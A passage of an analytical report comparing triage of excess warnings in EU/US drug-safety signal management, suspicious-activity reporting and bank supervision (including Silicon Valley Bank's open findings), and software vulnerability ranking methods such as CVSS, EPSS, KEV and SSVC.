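Other reports can hide a real problem, an effect called masking. Suppose the database also contains 1,500 fainting reports about an older drug well known for causing it. Fainting then makes up 2% of other drugs' reports as well, and the new medicine's PRR falls to 1. A common side effect of the medicine itself can also lower its PRR. If the medicine had 1,000 extra reports of nausea, the 20 fainting reports would be only 1% of its total, and the PRR would drop just below 2. A vaccination campaign could distort many ratios at once, and a joint group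 of EMA and national regulators has assessed how much COVID-19 reports masked other signals.

Duplicates matter most when there are few reports. If a doctor, a pharmacist and the manufacturer each report the same patient, a single case can reach the threshold of three. EMA assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025 and created 106,666 combined reports from them. That was twice as many as in 2024, partly because a better algorithm recognised duplicates more precisely, but about the same as in 2023.

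Findings are also easy to produce in drug safety, because anyone can download public reports and calculate ratios for thousands of combinations of drug and reaction. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a significant increase in published studies of this kind and links it to the growing availability of public data. A computer can calculate the ratios in moments, but someone with medical training still has to work out whether the drug is responsible. EMA's reviewers search the scientific literature for signals, and 27% of the candidates they reviewed in 2025 came from it, up from 22% in 2024. The figures don't show how many of those came from disproportionality studies.

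### From a pattern to a decision

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the European Union's formal process for deciding which signals to investigate, and EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) updates it.

Regulators begin prioritizing at the detection stage by screening drugs more or less often according to risk. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency's system generated 14,555 screening reports on 2,799 active substances. Slightly more than half were monthly, and the rest came every three or six months. Regulators check a new drug, or one that many people take, more often than an old one with a well-known record, which saves reviewers' time even before they find any signals.

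Whoever detects a signal then validates it, which means checking that there is enough evidence to justify further work. In the fainting example, a reviewer would first check whether the label already mentions fainting, then remove duplicate reports and read the remaining cases. The reviewer would look for whether patients fainted soon after taking the medicine, stopped fainting when they came off it, and fainted again when they restarted. The reviewer would also check whether they were taking something else that could explain the fainting.

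A named person or authority then decides whether EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), needs to look at the validated signal. For drugs approved centrally for the whole EU, a committee member called the rapporteur decides. For most others, a lead country does, and the list that divides this work among countries covers 1,695 substances. Confirming a signal means only that the committee should discuss it, not that the drug caused the harm.

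The committee sets priorities by considering how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug, and whether those people include vulnerable groups such as children. It also considers what would happen if patients stopped treatment and whether they have alternatives, because a warning can frighten people away from a drug they need.

Each step has its own usual time limit:

| Step | Who is responsible | Usual time |
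|---|---|---|
| Confirm a validated signal | Rapporteur or lead country | 30 days |
| Supply further data | Manufacturer | 2 months |
| Assess the data | Safety committee | 60 days |
| Publish the recommendation | EMA | Within a month of the meeting |
| Apply to change the label | Manufacturers of all affected products | Often 2 or 3 months from publication |

The committee can shorten or extend the time for supplying and assessing data, depending on the possible harm. Manufacturers must report the most urgent problems, such as an unexpected rise in deaths during a study, within three working days of recognising them. EMA asks manufacturers to reserve this route for problems that cannot wait, so that less urgent reports don't overwhelm it.

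### How many candidates survive

EMA's own team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Sent to the safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

National regulators sent another 27 signals, so the committee took up 60 in all. EMA doesn't say how many candidates national regulators reviewed, so these figures don't show what share of all candidates reached the committee. EMA's *Six-year review shows success of the EU signal management system* gives that share for the years after the 2012 reform, when the committee assessed 453 of more than 26,000 potential signals, or fewer than 2%.

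Of the 60 signals in 2025, 26 led to a recommendation to change the label and 12 needed only routine monitoring. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review. The other 21 were still open at the end of the year. Two thirds of the signals the committee had finished with led to a label change. Some of those changes concerned minor effects, such as eyelash growth in patients taking the cancer drug afatinib.

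Most of the selection happens at the first review. Reviewers close a candidate as "not validated" when the evidence is too weak at the time. It may still be a real side effect, and new reports can reopen it. The annual figures don't show how many real side effects reviewers dropped.

EMA has also closed a route for reporting signals. From February 2018, a pilot required manufacturers of selected drugs to search the EudraVigilance database and notify regulators of any signals they found. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 standalone notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. A new EU regulation ended the pilot in 2025 and dropped the duty to send these notifications, although manufacturers must still monitor the database and report urgent problems. The low yield doesn't prove that manufacturers rarely find real side effects, because they could also apply directly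 for a label change or describe a signal in their periodic safety reports.

### How long patients wait

In the first six years, the median time from confirming a signal to recommending a measure against the risk was five months, and the fastest recommendation took five days. *A description of signals during the first 18 months* found that the committee took a median of 30 days to reach a decision, with a mean of 75 and a maximum of 273. This median may be shorter because it includes other kinds of decision.

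After a five-month assessment, publication can take up to a month and the manufacturer's application for a new label another two or three, so the application comes roughly seven to nine months after the signal is confirmed. Doctors then have to notice the new wording. The process also starts late in a drug's life, since the drugs behind signals in those first 18 months had already been on the market for a median of 12 years.

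EMA doesn't seem to have a growing backlog at the first review, with 175 candidates still under review at the end of 2025 and 179 at the end of 2024. If the queue is steady and the end-of-year count is typical, Little's law implies that a candidate waits about 53 days on average, since 1,201 arrive each year.

The law requires the FDA to publish a list of potential signals every quarter (see FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*), and the agency includes the status of each. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 signals published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 of them (68.5%), including 93% of those that were at least three years old. Some signals stay open for many months. In March 2026, for example, the agency was still evaluating a possible link between acetaminophen (paracetamol) and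 severe allergic reactions that it had included in its list for April to June 2025.

About 78% of the resolved signals led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change. The same study also looked for published research on signals from 2014 and 2015, and found some for 57 resolved signals. Only 17 of these had at least one published study that supported the FDA's action. The agency may have had evidence it didn't publish, or it may have needed to investigate more thoroughly. Either way, the share of signals resolved is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions.

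### Ranking by more than the ratio

Disproportionality gives a vague report as much weight as a detailed one. Since 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has ranked candidate signals with a statistical model called vigiRank. The model combines disproportionality with how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, and whether they include a written account of the case.

*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the score with an invented drug that has eight reports. Three are detailed, three are recent, three include a written account, and the reports are disproportionate in four countries. This combination scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.34. A combination with only disproportionality in its favour scores 0.023.

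They then compared the results of the centre's May 2014 vigiRank search with those from its old method. Both searches covered serious reactions to new drugs, with at most 30 reports from at least two countries.

| | vigiRank (2014) | Disproportionality (2009–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth reviews | 18 | 215 |
| Signals | 6 | 19 |
| First reviews per signal | 32 | 84 |

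With vigiRank, reviewers needed fewer than half as many first reviews to find a signal. The number of in-depth reviews, which take much more work, dropped even further, from 11 per signal to 3.

The comparison has several weaknesses. With only six signals, the true yield could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7% of first reviews. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods between the two periods, although Caster and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. More importantly, reviewers started with vigiRank's highest scores and worked down, whereas they used to look at every combination that crossed a threshold for the first time. Part of the gain may therefore come from reading only the top of the list. Nobody reviewed the combinations with low scores, so the number of signals vigiRank missed is unknown. Caster and colleagues, who work at the centre that developed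 the method, call for independent verification.

The choice of test cases also matters. In *A prediction model‐based algorithm for computer‐assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions*, Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2017) developed a Dutch ranking model with five candidate predictors and checked it against side effects already on drug labels. Caster and colleagues consider this a less relevant test than using past signals from when they were new. Known side effects may be easier to spot because doctors already look for them.

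Regulators are also starting to use AI. The FDA's new database has AI tools for redacting and digitising reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). EMA lists pilots on searching the literature and judging individual cases automatically, but its annual report gives no results. Digitising reports faster gets them to reviewers sooner but doesn't reduce the number of cases they have to read.

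### What software teams could borrow

A software project could separate validating a finding from deciding what to do about it, as the European process does. The European committee sees only signals that someone has already checked and that a named person or authority has confirmed. Outside firms do this checking for some of Anthropic's findings, but many reports still go straight to maintainers.

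Separate time limits for each stage would also help. The usual 90-day countdown in software covers checking, repair and release together, so a missed deadline doesn't show which stage caused the delay. If Larkpix allowed two weeks for confirming a report and six for writing a fix, its volunteers could see where they needed help. Time limits don't add capacity, though, as NIST's missed deadline showed.

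EMA also requires everyone involved to record their decisions and reasons, including for signals they drop. The same practice could save software maintainers a lot of repeated work. Many people now run similar AI tools on the same code, and a short note on why Larkpix rejected a finding would let the next person's tool discard the same finding. The note would also make the case easier to reopen if someone found a new way to attack.

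The drug safety figures don't show that such a process could cope with a surge. EMA's reviewers have had fewer candidates each year since 2020, when they had 1,888, while the number of new CVE records more than doubled in a year. Software teams also can't expect a first review to remove three quarters of their findings as too weak, because outside firms judged 94% of the Anthropic findings they checked to be real. Reviewing findings for security impact might remove more, since curl's maintainers classed only 5 of 45 findings as vulnerabilities.

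Drug safety differs most from software security in having no adversary. A drug doesn't become more dangerous because regulators gave a signal low priority, but attackers can look for flaws that defenders have postponed. Publication is also much safer for drugs. EMA usually lists confirmed signals in a public agenda on the Monday of the committee's meeting, often months before anyone knows whether the drug is to blame. Doctors who read it can watch their patients more closely. A similar agenda for unfixed software flaws would show attackers where to look.

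## What happens when banks and supervisors produce more warnings than anyone acts on?

Authorities can fine a bank that decides not to report a doubtful payment if the payment turns out to be criminal, whereas EMA's reviewers can drop a weak drug safety signal without risking a fine. Banks therefore have a reason to report whenever they are unsure, and investigators receive millions of reports a year. Bank examiners issue their own warnings about weaknesses in the banks, and Silicon Valley Bank had 31 of these open when it collapsed in 2023.

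### Millions of suspicious activity reports

American financial institutions send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that makes them available to investigators. They filed 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 12,870 a day (ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025)), and 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year (OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*). Another FinCEN count gives 4.1 million for the calendar year 2025, up 8% from 2024 (Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026)). It's safer not to mix the two series, because the fiscal year starts only three months before the calendar year, which is unlikely to explain a gap of 700,000.

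Britain received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, 0.6% fewer than the year before, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The authorities still denied suspected criminals a record £382.6 million that year, so better results don't always require more reports. Banks filed 84% of the total, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. The agency picks out the most sensitive reports and sends them to the bodies that should investigate. It makes most of the others available to the police. It doesn't routinely tell a bank what became of its report.

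These totals leave out the alerts that bank analysts looked at and dismissed. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 alerts and its analysts file 50 reports. The 95% dismissal rate isn't quite a false alert rate, because some of the 950 dismissed alerts may have pointed to real crimes and some of the 50 reports may concern innocent customers. The bank seldom finds out. A software maintainer, by contrast, can often check whether a reported flaw is real by running a proof of concept.

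### How many reports do investigators use?

Investigators clearly use some suspicious activity reports. In nearly 80% of investigations by the criminal branch of the US tax authority, the main suspects were associated with such reports, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. At the FBI, 15.4% of active investigations in the 2023 fiscal year were directly linked to these reports or to the reports that banks must file on large cash transactions (RegReport's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money laundering reports linked to* (2024)). The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that suspicious activity reports had helped with 36% of the value of assets denied to criminals in the year to March 2023.

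All three percentages are shares of cases or money, so they don't show what share of reports was used. If banks file a million reports and 800 out of 1,000 cases each use a different report, then 80% of cases used a report but only 0.08% of reports contributed to a case. RegReport does give one count of reports, connecting 21,927 of them with work on terrorism, organised crime, drugs, corruption and similar areas. That is about 0.5% of the number filed in the following year.

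The other 99.5% can still be useful, because an investigator may search for a suspect's name years later and find a report that nobody read when it arrived. A link to a case doesn't prove that the report helped, though, since investigators may already have known what it contained.

### Why banks "cry wolf"

The economist Előd Takáts built a model of how too much reporting can make reports less useful. In the model, which Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, sets out for a single transaction, five things happen:

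1. The transaction is either legal or money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it a high or low signal of suspicion but never certainty.
3. If it has monitored the transaction, the bank decides whether to report it. Filing a report also costs money.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate.
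5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legal transaction.

In an invented set of 1,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transactions and for 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only these 180, half of its reports are correct. Among the other 820, only 10, or about 1.2%, are laundering.

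In the model, the government's optimal effort on a transaction is proportional to the chance that it involves laundering, so the government should put 41 times as much effort into a reported transaction as into an unreported one. Suppose investigators find out the truth about 41% of the reported transactions and 1% of the rest, or 82 in all. If the bank reports everything instead, they have to spread the same 82 investigations over all 1,000 transactions.

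| | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Reports that are correct | 50% | 10% |
| Transactions investigated | 82 | 82 |
| Launderers caught | 37 | 8 |

A bank that reports everything helps investigators no more than one that reports nothing. Reporting everything also costs more, because the bank has to monitor the transactions and write the reports.

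#### What fines and fees do

Whether the bank reports a low-signal transaction depends on a simple comparison. It does so if

fine × chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it > cost of filing.

If filing a report costs a bank $100, a transaction has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering, a fine of about $820,000 makes the expected penalty for not reporting equal to the cost of filing. With any larger fine, the bank saves money by reporting everything. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, a fine below about $31,000 makes it cheaper for the bank to stop monitoring and pay the occasional fine. Reports are most useful when the fine is between these two levels.

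Cheaper reporting narrows that range. If filing costs only $1, the fine must be at least about $11,300 to make monitoring worthwhile, but any fine above $8,200 makes the bank report everything, so no fine works. Takáts warned that technology would probably push reporting costs down. He suggested charging banks a fee for each report, and returning the money to the industry if the aim is only to change what banks report. In the example, a $99 fee would restore the original range.

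Another prediction is that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government puts more effort into investigating serious crimes, so a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be fined. If the chance of uncovering unreported laundering doubles to 2%, the largest safe fine halves to $410,000.

#### Does the evidence fit?

Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

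This pattern fits the model but doesn't prove it. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and nobody can measure money laundering precisely. The national totals also don't show whether the extra reports came from the banks that had the most to fear from fines.

Italian data give a more direct test. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential records of inspections and of the quality of each bank's reports. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. So pressure doesn't always lead banks to file just more poor reports. This fits the model, in which pressure on a bank that monitors too little should produce more good reports. Inspections, unlike fines,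 may also teach banks what to look for.

The model's weakest assumption is that the government learns only whether a report exists. Real reports contain names, amounts and a description, and investigators can search them. If investigators can tell from the text which reports to read, extra reports dilute the useful ones less than the table suggests.

### Easing the pressure to report

American banks still have strong reasons to file. According to OlarteMoure, FinCEN's civil penalties exceeded $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with $35 million in 2004.

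In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed rules that would let banks shift effort in their anti-money-laundering programmes from low-risk to high-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts in the proposal that a bank can't detect and report every illicit transaction. Once a bank had a proper programme in place, regulators would generally take major action only over "significant or systemic failures."

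This resembles Takáts's first remedy, since a bank would have less to fear from a single missed report. It may not reduce the number of reports much, because the duty to file them stays the same. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, says the proposal leaves out reforms such as changes to that duty and more openness from law enforcement about how it uses the reports. The proposal also doesn't include a reporting fee.

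### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Unlike with suspicious activity reports, supervisors choose how many findings to issue and know exactly who has to act on them. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, uses two grades of finding. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is important, but the bank can deal with it over a reasonable period. A matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) is more urgent. According to the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2023), a finding typically stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has corrected the problem, and they can raise an MRA to an MRIA if the bank is too slow. The next step is enforcement action, which ranges from informal agreements to legal orders and fines.

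Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It took in large deposits, most of them above the insurance limit, and put much of the money into long-term securities. Those securities lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March, when customers were expected to withdraw another $100 billion.

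The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. The review's *Executive Summary* puts the number of open findings at 31, "about triple the number observed at peer firms." That implies roughly ten at a typical peer, though the summary gives neither the peer figure nor the names of the banks. The number also partly reflects how closely examiners were looking, and a bank with the same weaknesses that was examined less closely could have had far fewer findings. In 2021, a new team took over as the bank grew, and the planned staff rose from about 8 people to 20. Based on the dates in the Federal Reserve's list, 24 of the 31 findings came after that change.

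The total also mixes very different problems. Fifteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Only seven directly concerned the two issues central to the collapse, liquidity (the ability to pay depositors on demand) and interest rates.

| Subject | Findings | Opened | Time open at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest finding: oversight of technology | 1 | June 2019 | 45 months |
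| Liquidity | 6 | 2 November 2021 | 16 months |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | 31 May 2022 | 9 months |
| Interest rate modelling | 1 | 15 November 2022 | 4 months |

The interest rate finding looks recent only because supervisors took so long to issue it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, they had noticed weaknesses during the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but at first raised them only as advice or in conversation. The bank had been breaching its own limits for long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017.

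#### Detection, escalation and correction

Part of the failure was in detection. Supervisors rated the bank's liquidity "strong" until 2021, relying on standard measures that treated its deposits as stable. Even after issuing six findings about how the bank managed liquidity, they still believed it had enough.

Supervisors were also slow to escalate. In November 2021 the new team considered lowering the bank's governance rating but waited because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The downgrade didn't come until August 2022. Staff then began drafting an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. The Federal Reserve says they worked on it for more than seven months, and it was still a draft when the bank failed.

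The bank, meanwhile, did too little to correct the problems. Its own stress test in August 2022 showed that in a crisis it would run about $18 billion short within 30 days. It made plans to raise more cash but also changed the test's assumptions that October, which cut the amount it appeared to need by about $13 billion without adding any money. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says that supervisors knew of the changes and planned to examine them in 2023. Examiners had pointed out gaps in the bank's emergency funding plan in November 2021, and 16 months later the bank had closed only some of them.

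Faster correction might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve thinks better access to emergency funding would probably have made the failure more orderly without preventing it. An earlier enforcement action could have limited the risks the bank took, but nobody can know whether that would have prevented the failure.

#### Why supervisors waited

A shortage of staff may have contributed. Between 2016 and 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37%, while the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3%. But the review also cites a culture of consensus, and pressure from policymakers to gather more evidence and put less burden on banks. In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect an informal enforcement action over its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

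The effect of that pressure is hard to establish, by the review's own account. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog calls the review's conclusions about it the most interesting and "the most nebulous." A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the material the Federal Reserve had released was selective and incomplete, and argued that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks.

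*Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for when to move from a finding to an enforcement action. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in the same week. Supervisors had known of problems at both since as early as 2018 but had taken no enforcement action against either. GAO recommended clearer criteria, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures.

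In a November 2024 follow-up, also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature, had no central system for tracking its recommendations to banks. That made it harder to notice the same risk emerging at several banks at once.

### Fewer findings, tied to financial harm

Two of the three federal bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), have since decided to issue findings on narrower grounds. They proposed a joint rule in October 2025 and completed it in August 2026, effective 2 November.

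The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and has caused, or would be likely to cause if it continued, material harm to the bank's finances. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts (Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026)). Examiners must apply much the same test before issuing an MRA, but they can also issue one if a bank has broken a banking law (Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026)). The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026)).

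Regulators argue that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this. Its managers had dozens of findings to answer, and the Federal Reserve says the bank's board often treated them as a compliance exercise. A shorter list might have drawn more attention to the six findings about liquidity.

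Examiners who must show likely material harm could miss early warnings, because weak management usually shows up before financial harm does. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank was still reporting good financial results, and supervisors agreed that its safety didn't appear threatened. Under a material-harm requirement, examiners might well have hesitated to issue that May's three governance findings. GAO instead wanted Congress to require early action on signs such as poor management and interest rate risk, because a bank's capital often falls only later. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors look at future risks as well as financial indicators.

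A practice can still qualify under the rule if it would be likely to cause damage later. But if examiners demand as much proof as the Silicon Valley Bank team did, a narrower rule will probably make the delays worse. The rule also does nothing to speed up the step from an open finding to an enforcement action, where much of the time was lost.

The FDIC is also reviewing old findings in two categories it has abolished. It will turn some into MRAs and close the rest, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The number of open findings will therefore fall even if no bank corrects anything, just as NIST's queue shrank when the agency relabelled its records.

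### Applying this to software findings

Takáts's argument about the cost of reporting applies to software, though his advice about fines doesn't, because nobody fines a security researcher for missing a flaw. When an AI model can write a plausible report for almost nothing, a finder who might earn money or credit has little reason to hold back a weak one. The maintainers then have to check it, and whoever sends the report should bear some of that burden.

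Software projects can charge for reports more fairly than bank regulators could. Takáts's fee would apply to good and bad reports alike, because nobody can determine later how suspicious the bank had reason to be. Maintainers can usually tell whether a flaw is real, so they can charge only for poor reports, as some bounty platforms do by keeping the deposits on spam. Instead of charging a fee, projects can ask reporters to check their findings first. A company that scans thousands of projects can pay for independent checks, while a volunteer with one finding can spend an hour reproducing it.

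Silicon Valley Bank's list is also a reason to record more about a backlog than the number of open findings. Suppose Larkpix has 31 open findings, all minor and less than a month old, and another library has three, including a serious flaw that its maintainers confirmed 16 months ago. The second library needs help first, but a ranking by number of open findings would put Larkpix at the top. Publishing the severity and age of each group of findings would correct that. For serious flaws, the maintainers could also record who has to act next and by what date, so that a missed date leads to a decision instead of more evidence-gathering.

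## How well do existing methods rank software flaws?

A software team that can't fix every flaw has to choose which to fix first. Five methods can help, but they often rank the same flaw differently because they measure different things.

### What each method measures

CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst rates factors such as how an attacker would reach the flaw, how complex the attack is and how much harm it could do, and a formula combines the ratings. The base score doesn't reflect how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw.

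The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. A score of 0.05 means a 5% chance. FIRST, the association of security teams that also developed CVSS, publishes new scores every day. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes the inputs, which include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS details, mentions of it online and any public attack code. EPSS leaves out how much damage an attack would do and how well a particular organisation has protected itself.

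CISA's KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, without ranking them. The listing date doesn't show when the attacks began, and flaws that aren't listed may also be under attack.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. Someone answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an action, such as fixing it by a deadline. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the questions usually cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control an attacker would gain, whether attackers can reach the system, and how an attack would affect safety or essential services. Software makers and operators can use different trees because they make different decisions.

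Reachability analysis checks whether the vulnerable code can run in a particular product, and whether an attacker's data can get to it. According to Sistany, a published flaw in an outdated component is worth nothing to an attacker if the program never calls the faulty code, while a memory error in code that reads files from strangers can be worth a lot. The Larkpix flaw could be either, depending on the product. The web shop opens pictures that customers upload, but a printer that only opens its own built-in icons would never open an image with a false width.

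### One flaw, five answers

The flaw CVE-2025-68613 shows how much the methods' answers can differ. It entered the NVD on 19 December 2025, and *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructs its scores for two later dates. The SSVC row below uses the decision table that CISA adopted in June 2026 and assumes that the affected machine is exposed to the internet, that attackers can't automate the attack, and that a successful attack gives them full control.

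| Method | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| EPSS | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| KEV catalogue | Not listed | Not listed |
| SSVC | Fix within 14 days | Fix within 14 days |
| Reachability | Depends on the installation | Depends on the installation |

After a week, a team with time for only 5% of new flaws would have chosen this flaw under either CVSS or EPSS. By day 30 it had dropped off the CVSS list because the NVD now had its own, lower score, which Martinuz and Ceravolo used in place of the earlier one from another organisation. The flaw was no less dangerous, and its EPSS estimate had meanwhile risen eighteenfold.

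CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 11 March 2026, so a team that waited for the listing would have left the flaw open for 82 days after publication. Under the assumptions above, the listing would have shortened the SSVC deadline from 14 days to three. A team whose installation never runs the vulnerable code could have safely put off the fix throughout this period, whatever the other four methods indicated.

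### Precision and recall

Researchers compare ranking methods by their precision and recall. For a patching rule, precision is the share of chosen flaws that attackers later exploit, and recall is the share of all exploited flaws that the rule chose. (For reports, precision meant the share that describe real flaws.) *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) calls these measures efficiency and coverage.

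Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, attackers will exploit 20 of them, and the company can fix 100.

| How the company chooses 100 flaws | Exploited flaws fixed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| With a useful ranking | 12 | 12% | 60% |
| With perfect foresight | 20 | 20% | 100% |

Even with perfect foresight, 80 of the 100 fixes would go to flaws that nobody would have exploited, so low precision doesn't prove that a rule is bad when exploitation is rare. Exploited flaws that a ranking overlooks, like the eight that the useful ranking missed, are usually the greater worry.

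If the company fixes fewer flaws, precision tends to rise and recall to fall. Suppose attackers will exploit 6 of the 20 top-ranked flaws. Fixing only those 20 gives a precision of 30%, but recall drops from 60% to 30%.

A policy of fixing every flaw rated high or critical may not narrow the choice enough. Between July and October 2026, 56% of new flaws had one of those ratings. With that mix, a company with 1,000 flaws and time to fix 100 would have 560 that qualified, and the policy wouldn't help it decide which to fix first.

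### Tests on real flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS and EPSS on 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, and on another 15,141 from the first quarter of 2026. They ranked the flaws in each group using only the scores available 30 days after publication, and chose the top 5%. They counted how many of these CISA added to the KEV catalogue over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Chosen by each method | Later in KEV | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
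|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January–March 2026 | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Of the 40 flaws from 2025 that later entered the catalogue, a random selection of 5% of all flaws would have caught about two. The top 5% of the EPSS list caught 16, eight times as many as chance, but missed the other 24. Half of those 16 were in the top 1% of the list. A team working through the top 5% would have handled about 120 flaws for each one that later entered the catalogue. CVSS did two and a half times as well as chance.

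CVSS gives many flaws the same score. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places had to be filled from a larger number of flaws that all scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by publication date, earliest first. Depending on the tie-break, CVSS could have caught between three and nine of the exploited flaws, but EPSS would have caught more in every case. In the 2026 group, CVSS could have caught between one and five, which makes its lead over EPSS meaningless. That group has only 11 exploited flaws, too few to show whether either method is getting worse.

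The CVSS results also relied on scores from organisations other than NIST. Without those scores, CVSS would have caught one flaw instead of five in 2025 and none instead of four in 2026. The quality of outside scores matters more now that NIST calculates fewer of its own.

The test leaves out the flaws that attackers used soonest. CISA had already added 92 of the 2025 flaws to its catalogue by the thirtieth day, 70 of them within a week of publication, and it added 40 more over the following six months. A ranking made after a month therefore comes too late for most of the flaws that end up in the catalogue. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies which found that EPSS scores were often low when serious flaws entered the catalogue. One of them also found that some flaws had no score.

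#### Have the scores stopped working?

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) measured how long after publication each of 1,632 flaws was listed as exploited in the European Union's vulnerability database. The flaws with the highest EPSS scores tended to be exploited later than the others, and nearly half of the fastest-exploited flaws had low scores. Severity made little difference. For flaws published since 2024, the typical delay was between 3 and 11 days in every CVSS band. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that manufacturers can no longer use these scores to find the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit.

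The data don't support that conclusion, because they include only flaws that had been exploited. Suppose EPSS gave high scores to all 20 exploited flaws in the company's list and low scores to the other 980. It would be a perfect guide to which flaws to fix, even if the highest scores among those 20 belonged to the flaws that attackers used last. Mayoral-Vilches tested how well scores matched the order of attacks within such a group, whereas Martinuz and Ceravolo tested whether a score separates flaws that attackers will use from those they won't. In 2025, EPSS still separated them far better than chance.

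The European data also aren't independent, since 99.8% of the flaws are in CISA's catalogue too. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that sells automated defences for robots, acknowledges this overlap and that the data cover only exploited flaws. The finding about speed is still useful, because if attackers use a moderately severe flaw as quickly as a critical one, a team gains little by fixing exploited flaws in order of severity.

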